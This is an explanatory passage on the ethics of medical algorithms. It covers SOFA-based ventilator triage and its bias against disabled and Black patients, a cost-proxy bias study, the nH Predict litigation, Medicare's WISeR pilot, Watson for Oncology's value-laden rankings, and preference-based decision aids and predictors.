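In the spring of 2020, American states and hospitals prepared for a shortage of ventilators. Many of their plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys, for a total of 0 to 24. Jean-Louis Vincent and colleagues published it in 1996 to describe how sepsis damages the organs, not to choose between patients.

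A model policy from the University of Pittsburgh, which Douglas White and Bernard Lo explained in *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), converted the score into priority points:

| SOFA score | Priority points |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | 1 |
| 6 to 8 | 2 |
| 9 to 11 | 3 |
| 12 or more | 4 |

In the March 2020 version, a patient received 2 more points for a major illness that substantially reduced long-term survival, or 4 more if she was likely to die of it within a year. Patients with totals of 1 to 3 came first, followed by those with 4 or 5, then those with 6 to 8. SOFA was a proxy for the chance of surviving the present illness, and the extra points were a proxy for how long the patient might live afterwards.

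The score predicted survival from COVID-19 poorly. Robert Raschke and colleagues (2021) tested it on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators. Its accuracy was 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and age alone did better, at 0.66. One likely reason is that these patients all had failing lungs and often little else wrong, so their scores were similar.

The argument for using such a score is that it saves lives. Suppose 100 patients each need a ventilator and only 50 are available. Sixty of the patients would survive with a ventilator, and none would survive without one. A lottery would save 30 people on average, and perfect foresight would save 50. A score with an accuracy of 0.59 would save about 33, if the scores of survivors and non-survivors follow bell curves of equal width. Three extra lives matter a great deal, but most of the case for triage by survival rests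 on the assumption that it would save closer to 50.

The case for using predictions is strong when they are accurate. In the dispute between Harris and Singer over QALYs, a patient's chance of being rescued was 50% under every rule. Here it is 30% under the lottery and 50% under perfect foresight, so someone who doesn't yet know how ill she will be has a reason to prefer perfect foresight, even if she cares only about surviving. The argument is less persuasive to someone who already has a serious lung disease and can guess where she would rank.

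SOFA also misjudged some disabled people. It scores the brain using a coma scale that includes speech. A woman with cerebral palsy who has never spoken gets 1 point for speech instead of 5, which lowers her from 15 to 11 on the coma scale and adds 2 points to her SOFA score. If she scores 10 for her other organs, her total rises to 12, and she drops from the first priority group to the second because of a disability that may not affect whether she survives pneumonia. Similarly, a person on long-term dialysis can receive the maximum 4 points for the kidneys even when not acutely ill. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) examined more than 100,000 admissions to 27 hospitals and found that SOFA also overestimated the risk of death for Black patients compared with White patients.

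Disability organisations complained to HHS in March 2020 that several state triage plans broke Section 504 and related laws. Some plans did more than rely on a biased score. An older plan in Alabama described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for ventilators, and the state withdrew it in April. Utah agreed that August to stop considering long-term life expectancy, to adjust the SOFA score for patients whose disabilities affected it, and to let people keep ventilators they brought from home. In England, NICE recommended a frailty scale for intensive care decisions, but within days it told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or those with stable long-term disabilities.

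These corrections came from lawyers and officials before most hospitals had to ration anything. A patient who can't breathe is unable to dispute her coma score, so triage tools need correcting in advance.

Adjusting the coma score corrects a flaw in the proxy, but it doesn't help a patient whose disability does make her less likely to survive. She would rank low even if the prediction were perfect, so more data would not resolve an objection that her claim to be saved is as strong as anyone's. Utah partly accepted this objection when it stopped considering how long patients would live after discharge, giving up some expected years of life so that people with shorter life expectancies would not lose priority.

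### Medical costs as a measure of need

Health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing, quicker appointments and help with their medicines. Places are limited, so many health systems have used software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied one widely used algorithm, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

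Cost can serve as a proxy for need because sick people use more care and insurers record every bill, but it also depends on whether people can get care. For example, two patients might have the same five chronic illnesses. One sees her specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other can't take time off work and will cost $7,000. A program with a $10,000 cut-off would enrol the first and leave out the second, who may need more help, even if it predicted both costs correctly.

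Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less on average. The algorithm did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an ordinary test of how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed a problem. The team found the problem by comparing patients' health. Among patients with scores in the top 3%, whom the hospital automatically identified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

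The team then trained new models on the same patient data and found that changing what a model predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients among its top 3% of patients. The share was 14.1% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. After the developer worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

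This result is now old and covers one version of one program, so it doesn't show how that program performs today. It did change what regulators ask for. Within days of publication, New York's insurance and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software. In 2024 HHS issued a rule that requires health organisations receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use for patient care. Patients could do little, since few would have known they had a score. Doctors had more say, because the hospital asked them to consider patients who scored above the 55th percentile but below the automatic cut-off.

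The number of chronic illnesses is itself a proxy. It leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people who have trouble getting care. It also measures how ill someone is rather than how much the programme would help them. A patient with six illnesses who already has family carers may gain less than a patient with three who keeps running out of insulin. To measure benefit, the developer would have to compare how patients fare with and without the programme, a difficulty that transplant services also face.

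If someone solved that problem, the programme might start to favour moderately ill patients, because they respond best to a nurse's phone calls. People who think the sickest patients have the strongest claim would object, however accurate the tool was.

### Predicted days of rehabilitation

After a stroke or a broken hip, an older American may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where she receives nursing or therapy every day. If she belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private insurer provides her Medicare benefits and decides how long to pay for her stay. Medicare pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member, so the insurer saves money on every day it does not cover.

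nH Predict is a program that estimates, among other things, how long such a stay will last. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages care after hospital for several insurers and which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an advocacy newsletter, the program compares each new patient with the records of about six million others.

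The length of past stays is an imperfect guide to how long patients need care. One patient goes home because she can walk again, another because her daughter can take her in, and a third because her insurer has stopped paying. If insurers often ended stays too early, a program fitted to those stays would predict stays that are too short.

Even an unbiased average would be wrong for many patients. Suppose ten similar patients need 10, 10, 12, 12, 14, 14, 16, 18, 24 and 40 days in a skilled nursing facility. A program that predicts the average of 17 days for each of them is correct for the group as a whole, but if the insurer stopped paying at day 17, three patients would lose a total of 31 days of care they needed. Medicare instead covers a stay if, among other conditions, the individual patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only such a facility can provide.

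HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. That would be a margin of about four hours for a single patient with a predicted stay of 17 days. If the target applied to the average across a large caseload, it would be harmless as long as the predictions were right on average, but if they were too short, staff could meet it only by sending some people home early.

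### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. His estate and other members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end care that its members needed. According to the newsletter's account of the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died.

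In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken was in hospital with those injuries and received physical therapy in early July, and that the company received appeals on his behalf and did not cover his care after the denial. It denies wrongdoing. The company gives its fullest account of the software in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that care coordinators, who are usually nurses or therapists, can approve care, but that only physicians can deny it and they do so without relying on nH Predict.

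Even on that account, the program has some influence, because coordinators use its estimates to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay. A patient with a short predicted stay may therefore face an early review, and a physician could end her cover at each review. The company replies that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement.

The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a "90% error rate". The complaint bases this on the share of appealed denials that patients won, but it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, two of every 1,000 patients denied coverage would appeal, and we could infer almost nothing about the other 998 from their results. People probably appeal when their case is strong, so the true error rate could be far lower. It could also be high, since frail patients with good cases may lack the energy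 to appeal.

HEALTH CARE un-covered states that Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers or reviewers reversed roughly one denial in ten. Some reversals came after missing documents arrived, so not every reversal shows that the first decision was unreasonable.

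No court has decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care. In February 2025, the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that federal Medicare law displaced those claims, but that the court let two contract claims continue and did not require the plaintiffs to finish Medicare's appeals process first. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its members' insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

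A ruling for the plaintiffs would therefore not establish that Lokken needed more rehabilitation or that nH Predict is inaccurate. The public is also unlikely to learn exactly how the program works. In March 2026 a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how much they expected naviHealth to save. But the judge allowed the company to withhold the program's data, rules and source code (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests that the program may have contributed to the increase, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures.

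In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members paid too much for insurance because they didn't get the review they were promised. UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved, as a defence. On 1 September 2026 the magistrate judge allowed it to add that defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

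As of that month, the court had not decided whether to certify the case as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. Under the earlier timetable in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs were expected to request certification by the end of 2026 and the case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027, but the September changes may delay both. Humana faces a similar lawsuit over the same program and has until 13 January 2027 to oppose class certification, under the *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case.

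### Rules on individual circumstances

Since January 2024, federal regulations have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on each member's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applied this requirement to software in guidance issued in February 2024. A plan may use software to predict how long a stay will last, but it can't end the stay based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer qualifies.

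In the ten-patient example, this rule would protect the three people who needed more than 17 days, but only if the reassessment was genuine. A patient who thinks it wasn't can ask an independent reviewer for a fast decision, but she must do so within a couple of days of receiving the notice, when she is often still too unwell to deal with paperwork.

Several states have passed laws for other kinds of insurance. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to rely only on data about groups of patients and requires a licensed clinician to make any denial on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials individually, and Texas restricts the use of automated systems to make them. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so these laws would probably not have helped Lokken. They also set few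 requirements for how thoroughly the clinician must review a case, and a tired reviewer may simply agree with the software.

A program that predicted exactly how many days of therapy would help each patient would remove the proxy's errors, but it could still conflict with what insurers owe their members. Under a 2013 legal settlement, Medicare accepts that patients can qualify for skilled care that keeps them from getting worse, even if they have no prospect of improving. An insurer that stopped paying whenever further improvement became small would be denying care that Medicare covers, however accurately it measured the improvement. Members are entitled to that care even if another patient would gain more from the money.

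### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required them to get prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. Six private companies use AI to check requests for about a dozen kinds of treatment, including spinal steroid injections, skin substitutes and some knee operations.

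The software compares each request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS says licensed clinicians must make every recommendation not to pay. A doctor can also treat the patient without submitting a request, but then faces a review before payment. The software can assess only whether the paperwork meets the rules, which is a proxy for whether the treatment is worthwhile. It can misjudge a patient who needs an injection if her clinic has documented her case badly.

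There are good reasons to check some of these treatments. Skin substitutes, which cover wounds that won't heal, cost traditional Medicare $10.3 billion in 2024, and their average price per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that federal inspectors have warned of fraud in this market. But the same article describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who had received quarterly spinal injections for back pain for several years. He drove two and a half hours to his clinic, learned that he now needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later.

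Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett measured the pilot's early effects by comparing the six states with the rest of the country before and after it began. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% in the first six months and the other targeted treatments by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in treatments that did not need approval, which makes it more likely that the approval rule caused the fall. Neprash says they can't yet tell whether the care patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary. The data don't distinguish patients who gave up because of the delay from those who avoided a useless injection.

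The pilot is still running. Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or plans to correct problems such as slow replies and technical failures, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a US House committee voted on 9 June 2026 to cut off the pilot's funding, which does not by itself stop the programme.

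How CMS pays the companies is a separate problem. The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*, by health economists who think the pilot could save money, explains that each company receives a percentage of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments it denies. If the share were 10%, refusing a $1,000 injection would earn the company $100 whether the injection was useless or would have let the patient walk without pain. CMS says it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high rates of appeal, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026). Those penalties help only when somebody notices the mistake, and there is no sign of a mistake when a patient gives up without appealing.

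Cost control does not in itself measure anyone's welfare. A payment based on savings counts the cost of a treatment but not the health it brings, whereas net monetary benefit counts both. Savings can still improve people's lives if the money pays for better care elsewhere, but a private insurer that spends less on rehabilitation may use the money for lower premiums, other benefits or profit.

CMS could also measure how denials affect patients by asking independent clinicians to re-examine a random sample, including denials that nobody appealed, and by checking on the patients some months later. The savings would be a real gain for Medicare if most patients had lost nothing. If many were in more pain or had ended up in hospital, CMS would know how the denials had harmed them and could pay the companies for correct decisions instead of for denials.

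## Tools that take the patient's own values as an input

When patients aren't competing for care, a tool can rank each patient's options according to her own values. A cancer program that IBM sold in the 2010s prompted bioethicists to start arguing about whether medical AI should work this way.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer became famous in 2011 by beating Ken Jennings, the best human player of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, writes that IBM presented the win as the start of a technological revolution. IBM then worked with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York on Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for individual cancer patients.

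*Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes how the program worked. It took facts such as age, test results and cancer stage from the patient's record, and her doctor checked them. It then sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without her cancer coming back. The doctor could also look up each treatment's side effects and the research behind it.

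Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that Watson's advice came from a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who entered their own recommendations. Watson's ranking therefore reflected those doctors' judgement as well as the published evidence. IBM, however, advertised Watson's ability to read 200 million pages in three seconds.

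IBM also advertised how often Watson agreed with other doctors. In a study in India, it agreed with local specialists on 96.4% of lung cancers, 92.7% of rectal cancers and 81.0% of colon cancers. A study in Thailand found 83% agreement overall. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that IBM funded the first study and employed some of the second study's authors. In both studies, a case also counted as agreement if the specialists' choice appeared anywhere in the green or amber groups. Agreement doesn't establish that the advice suited the patients. Watson and the specialists could agree on the wrong treatment for a patient if both gave survival more weight than she did.

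IBM discontinued the product in 2020, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall*, which blames messy medical data and far too high expectations. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell part of its health business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, for more than $1 billion (Bloomberg News' *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022)). Neither account mentions patients' values, so Watson's commercial failure doesn't settle the ethical argument about it.

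### The argument over value flexibility

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist in Melbourne, began that argument in *Computer knows best?* (2019). She objected that Watson ranked treatments by one value for every patient, although one person with terminal cancer may want more chemotherapy and another only comfort. She also objected that the value was hidden, so doctors and patients might take the top-ranked treatment as the right answer when it was only the best one for someone with a particular aim.

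Rosalind McDougall wanted AI to be "value-flexible", with the patient's own values shaping the ranking from the start. She thinks discussing values after the ranking appears is not enough, because the patient can then only react to a list based on someone else's values. Suppose treatment P gives 30 months without recurrence but often damages the nerves in the hands, and treatment Q gives 26 months with few side effects. A violinist may prefer Q, but if the tool shows P in green as the recommended treatment and Q in amber, she has to argue against the recommendation to get the treatment that suits her.

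McDougall describes the value behind Watson's ranking as maximising lifespan. Disease-free survival is a slightly different measure, because a drug can delay a recurrence without making anyone live longer. So even a patient who cared only about living as long as possible could not be sure that the top-ranked treatment was best for her.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied with three objections. The first was that Watson used machine learning, not AI, so calling it AI made it sound more threatening than it was. Most computer scientists treat machine learning as a branch of AI. But the criticism of Watson doesn't depend on the label, because a printed chart that ranked treatments by disease-free survival would have the same fault.

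His second objection was that machine learning and large datasets make personalised care possible, and that a program using them could take account of patients' values better than an overworked oncologist can. He is right that one version of one product can't show what the technology is capable of. But his objection supports McDougall's proposal more than it answers her, because she was asking developers to build such a program. It also matters how the program learns the values. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Bundorf and Polyakova, 2022) discusses the common method of predicting what will satisfy a person from the choices of similar people. This method assumes that those people chose well, and plenty of evidence shows that people often don't. Training the program to copy experts instead replaces the patient's preferences with the experts', as Watson's training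 did.

Di Nucci's third objection was that Watson only gave advice, and the doctor and patient still made the decision. This safeguard works only if they can tell which part of the advice is evidence. "P gives four more months without recurrence" is evidence, but "P is recommended and Q is not" also depends on how much four months are worth. Di Nucci and colleagues later acknowledged that Watson supported the doctor's decision by producing its own solution, and that its list could do anything from barely influencing that decision to fully determining it.

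Di Nucci also observed that doctors pressed their own rankings on patients long before computers were involved, so a hospital can't solve the problem by switching the software off. He hoped that neutral algorithms might reduce this pressure, but an algorithm that ranks by disease-free survival isn't neutral, and it slants the advice the same way in every hospital that uses it.

His last worry was that putting the patient's values into the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. If a screen shows only a score of 71 for chemotherapy and 64 for palliative care, a doctor can't tell whether chemotherapy scores higher because it works well or because the patient is very afraid of dying. The worry is valid, but designers can address it by having the program show the medical forecasts and the patient's weights separately before it combines them. McDougall answered him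 in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), where she denied predicting a technological apocalypse and repeated that such systems bring opportunities as well as risks.

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) tried to make the dispute easier to settle with evidence. They used the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's distinction between decisional autonomy, which concerns how a person reaches a decision, and practical autonomy, which concerns her ability to act on it. They argued that the way Watson presented its results might affect decisional autonomy, and the way it produced its knowledge might affect practical autonomy. For example, a treatment that the program never learned about may never come up in the consultation, even if it would suit the patient well.

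They also proposed measuring Watson's effect by value congruence, which is how far patients' choices match what they say matters to them. Researchers already use this measure for patient decision aids, which are leaflets or programs that explain the options and help a patient choose. It would be a much better test than agreement with oncologists, but a tool that ignores values can still score well on it. If 80 of 100 patients would want chemotherapy by their own values, a program that persuades all 100 to have it achieves 80% congruence without asking about their values. Researchers would have to look separately at the other 20. They would also have to measure values independently of the tool, since patients who follow a ranking based on the weights they entered will match those weights automatically.

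### What individual care is worth

The benefit of asking patients what they value depends on how much their values differ. Suppose that, by their own weights, 60 of 100 patients would each gain 0.5 QALY from treatment A compared with treatment B, and the other 40 would each lose 0.4 QALY.

| Rule | 60 patients who do better with A | 40 patients who do better with B | Total compared with B for everyone |
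|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone gets A | +30 | −16 | +14 |
| Each gets the better option | +30 | 0 | +30 |

A health service that looks only at averages would give everyone A and gain 14 QALYs. Giving each patient the treatment that suits her gains 30, more than twice as much, with the same two treatments and the same medical knowledge. In general,

value of individualised care = average of each patient's best result − best average result

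which here is 0.30 − 0.14, or 0.16 QALY per patient. At £25,000 per QALY, that is worth £4,000, far more than a long conversation costs. If everyone did better with A, the difference would be zero and there would be no gain from asking.

The calculation assumes that the clinic learns each patient's preference correctly. If the clinic identifies the right option for only 80% of each group, the total falls to 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 16 = 20.8 QALYs, which is still well above the 14 from giving everyone A. At 60% it falls to 11.6, and the break-even point is about 65%. A poor questionnaire can therefore leave patients worse off overall than a sensible default, even though it seems to respect each patient's wishes.

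The health economists Anirban Basu and David Meltzer introduced this measure in 2007 as the expected value of individualised care. For 65-year-old American men with prostate cancer, they estimated it at about $70 million a year, compared with about $0.7 million for identifying the treatment that was most cost-effective on average. The gap is plausible because treatments for early prostate cancer have similar average survival but very different side effects, which some men mind much more than others. The $70 million is best read as an upper limit, since reaching it would require doctors to know each man's quality-of-life weights and act on them. Basu and Meltzer also showed that the result depends on insurance. A patient who doesn't pay for his treatment may choose one that is slightly better for him but costs far more than the improvement is worth.

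### Weighted criteria

The simplest value-flexible tools use a weighted sum. The program rates each option on several criteria, the patient says how much each criterion matters, and the score of an option is

Σ (patient's weight for a criterion × option's rating on it)

Annalisa, an online template for decision aids, combines ratings drawn from the evidence with weights set by the patient, and updates the scores on the screen as the patient adjusts the weights. Hassan, Slight and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids*, describe a version called ALProst, which helps men decide whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer. Clinicians found its display understandable and thought it gave patients a sense of ownership, but eight of the ten reported difficulties, including that it left out a patient's cardiovascular risk factors.

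Such a tool can go wrong if it asks for the weights carelessly. In an invented example, these are the percentages of men who avoid each bad outcome:

| Outcome avoided | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer | 98 | 97 |
| An unnecessary biopsy | 88 | 100 |
| Lasting side effects of treatment | 95 | 98 |

A man who divides 100 points by importance might give 60 to avoiding death, 10 to avoiding a biopsy and 30 to avoiding side effects. Compared with no test, the test then scores (0.6 × 1) − (0.1 × 12) − (0.3 × 3) = −1.5, so the tool advises against it. These weights imply that dying of cancer is only six times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which he probably doesn't believe. He was saying that death matters most, but the tool used his points to calculate how many biopsies or side effects would be as bad as one death.

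Swing weighting avoids this mistake because the program asks the man to compare the differences between the actual options. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) describes it along with other methods. Without having changed his mind, the same man might give 100 points to cutting his risk of death by one percentage point, 40 to cutting his risk of a biopsy by 12 points and 50 to cutting his risk of side effects by three. Having the test gains him the first benefit and declining it gains him the other two, so the test scores higher, by 100 to 90.

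Van Til and colleagues warn that overlapping criteria count the same effect twice. If a designer lists "incontinence" and "needing to wear pads" separately, surgery loses points for both, so the ranking is biased against surgery even when the patient sets his weights honestly.

### Preferences in a series of treatments

Many illnesses require a series of decisions, and a patient's priorities may change between them. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, propose a way to include preferences in a treatment policy with several stages. At each stage, the patient fills in a questionnaire and the program estimates a hidden number H for her preference. It then scores the result of treatment as

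U = Φ(H) × F + (1 − Φ(H)) × S

F measures how well the treatment works and S how well the patient avoids side effects, with higher numbers better for both. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts H into a weight between 0 and 1 for effectiveness, and avoiding side effects gets the remainder. A patient with an H of 0 gives each outcome a weight of 0.5. One with an H of 1 gives effectiveness a weight of 0.84, so she cares about it 5.3 times as much as avoiding side effects.

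Suppose one drug scores 8 for effectiveness and 3 for side effects, and another scores 5 and 7. The first patient's totals are 5.5 and 6.0, so she should have the second drug. The other patient's totals are about 7.2 and 5.3, so she should have the first.

The program estimates H from the pattern of answers, because some questions are more informative than others. In one of Zhong and Wang's simulated questionnaires, answers to the seventh question depended strongly on the patient's preference, while answers to the sixth were almost unrelated to it. The program then works backwards through the treatment, finding the best rule for the last stage first and then for the stage before, assuming the patient will receive the best treatment later. The finished rule is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the patient that a doctor can read.

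Zhong and Wang tested the method only on simulated patients, for whom they knew the right treatment. The figures show how often it found that treatment, or the right treatment at both stages:

| Simulated decision | Smaller sample | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, two treatments | 87.1% (300 patients) | 96.6% (1,000) |
| The same, with an earlier method | 70.6% (300) | 77.3% (1,000) |
| One stage, three treatments | 85.3% (300) | 97.5% (1,000) |
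| Two stages, three treatments at each | 81.6% to 91.6% (1,000) | 82.3% to 93.5% (2,000) |

Guessing would get both stages right about one time in nine. The results are weakest when the true rule isn't a decision tree, which is probably common in practice.

These figures also don't show that the method gives different treatments to patients with different values. In the one-stage simulations, Zhong and Wang set the effects so that the right treatment depended only on a patient's measured characteristics and beat the alternative by the same margin whatever the patient preferred. The trees also divide patients by their characteristics, not their questionnaire answers. Two patients with the same characteristics and opposite preferences would therefore get the same recommendation in those tests, based on the preferences of people like them. In the two-stage test, preferences could affect the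 second decision indirectly, through the score from the first stage. A developer could add the answers to the tree, since the mathematics allows a rule to use them directly. A useful test would then include patients who differ only in their preferences.

The method has other limits, some of which Zhong and Wang acknowledge. It handles only two competing outcomes, and the questionnaires take time. Real records would also have to include everything that influenced both the doctors' past choices and the patients' results, and no one could be sure that this condition was met for the sepsis programs.

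### Showing outcomes without a ranking

A tool can present outcomes separately instead of combining them. The Statin Choice aid, which Hassan and colleagues include in their review, shows a patient her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, how much a statin would reduce it and how likely side effects are. A companion aid for diabetes compares drugs by their effect on blood sugar, weight, dangerously low blood sugar, daily routine and cost. Neither aid needs utility weights, because the doctor and patient look at the results together and decide how much each outcome matters.

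This helps patients whose preferences a weighted sum can't represent. Imagine three treatments with scores out of ten for length of life and for comfort:

| Treatment | Length of life | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 2 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 |
| Gentle | 2 | 10 |

A patient may want the moderate treatment because she considers anything below 4 on either measure unacceptable, but it will not rank first at any slider setting. If length of life has a weight of w and comfort has a weight of 1 − w, the aggressive treatment beats the moderate one whenever w is above 0.375, and the gentle treatment beats it whenever w is below 0.625. At least one of these conditions is always true. She could find the moderate treatment immediately if the tool showed her a plain table instead.

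Leaving out the ranking doesn't remove every value judgement, since the designer still chooses which outcomes to show and in what order. It also gives the patient more to compare, with 25 facts for five drugs with five outcomes each, and some people would rather have a recommendation. The program can shorten the list without knowing the patient's values by removing any treatment that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. Zhong and Wang suggest that future versions of their method could produce a set of options that pass this test instead of a single answer.

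### Predicting the wishes of patients who can't speak

An unconscious patient can't use these tools. Doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted, but relatives often don't know. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which patients and their relatives answered the same hypothetical questions about treatment. The relatives predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time, barely above the 65% at which asking became worthwhile in the example of treatments A and B.

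The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from the preferences of people who resemble her in ways such as age and religion. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple forerunner, which predicted that people would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It predicted people's wishes correctly about 78% of the time, as often as relatives did in the same comparison.

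A predictor that is accurate on average can still make serious mistakes. If 78 of 100 patients with some condition would refuse a ventilator and 22 would want one, a program that always predicts refusal is right 78% of the time but wrong about every patient who wants one. Wrongly withholding treatment is also the worse error, because doctors can take a patient off a ventilator later but can't bring her back to life. If that error is four times as bad as wrongly giving treatment, doctors should treat whenever the chance that she wants it is above 20%. In this group, they should start treatment for all 100 patients, even though most would refuse it. The predictor should report the probability, and someone still has to judge how bad each error is.

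In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model that learns from the patient's own writing, such as emails, social media posts and earlier decisions about treatment. It might pick up views that the patient's age and religion don't reveal. But the language models in the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues could not recover a person's preferences from a few of their decisions, and emails to friends may be an even weaker guide to what someone would want after a severe stroke.

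Nathaniel Sharadin objects that such statistics are the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most people like her would refuse a ventilator, that doesn't show that she would, just as a high crime rate in a neighbourhood doesn't show that one resident is guilty. Defenders of the predictor reply that a court needs a reason to punish somebody, whereas doctors must either treat the patient or not, and ignoring good evidence won't make them more likely to do what she wanted. Another objection is that a program could push aside relatives, whom many patients trust to decide even if those relatives make mistakes. Doctors could address this by asking patients in advance whether they want a prediction, and by giving the family the result as information instead of an instruction.

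### Trials of preference elicitation

Trials have tested whether it helps conscious patients to state their values formally, and the results are less impressive than the theory. Van Til and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of methods that measure patients' preferences in numbers to help them decide. The most common method, used in 16 studies, was adaptive conjoint analysis, in which a program uses each answer to choose the next comparison. Nine studies used the analytic hierarchy process, which also set the American lung weights, and six used simple ranking.

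Most studies reported that the methods were feasible and that patients liked them, though some patients found them complicated. The evidence that the methods improved decisions was "limited and mixed". Only 13 of the 50 studies were experiments, and nine of those assigned patients at random. Four compared one numerical method with another, which is too few to show which works best. In 37 studies, the developers did not report using any guidelines on how to measure preferences or design decision aids. The review's search ended in April 2023, so it doesn't cover newer tools, and the review did not grade the quality of the studies.

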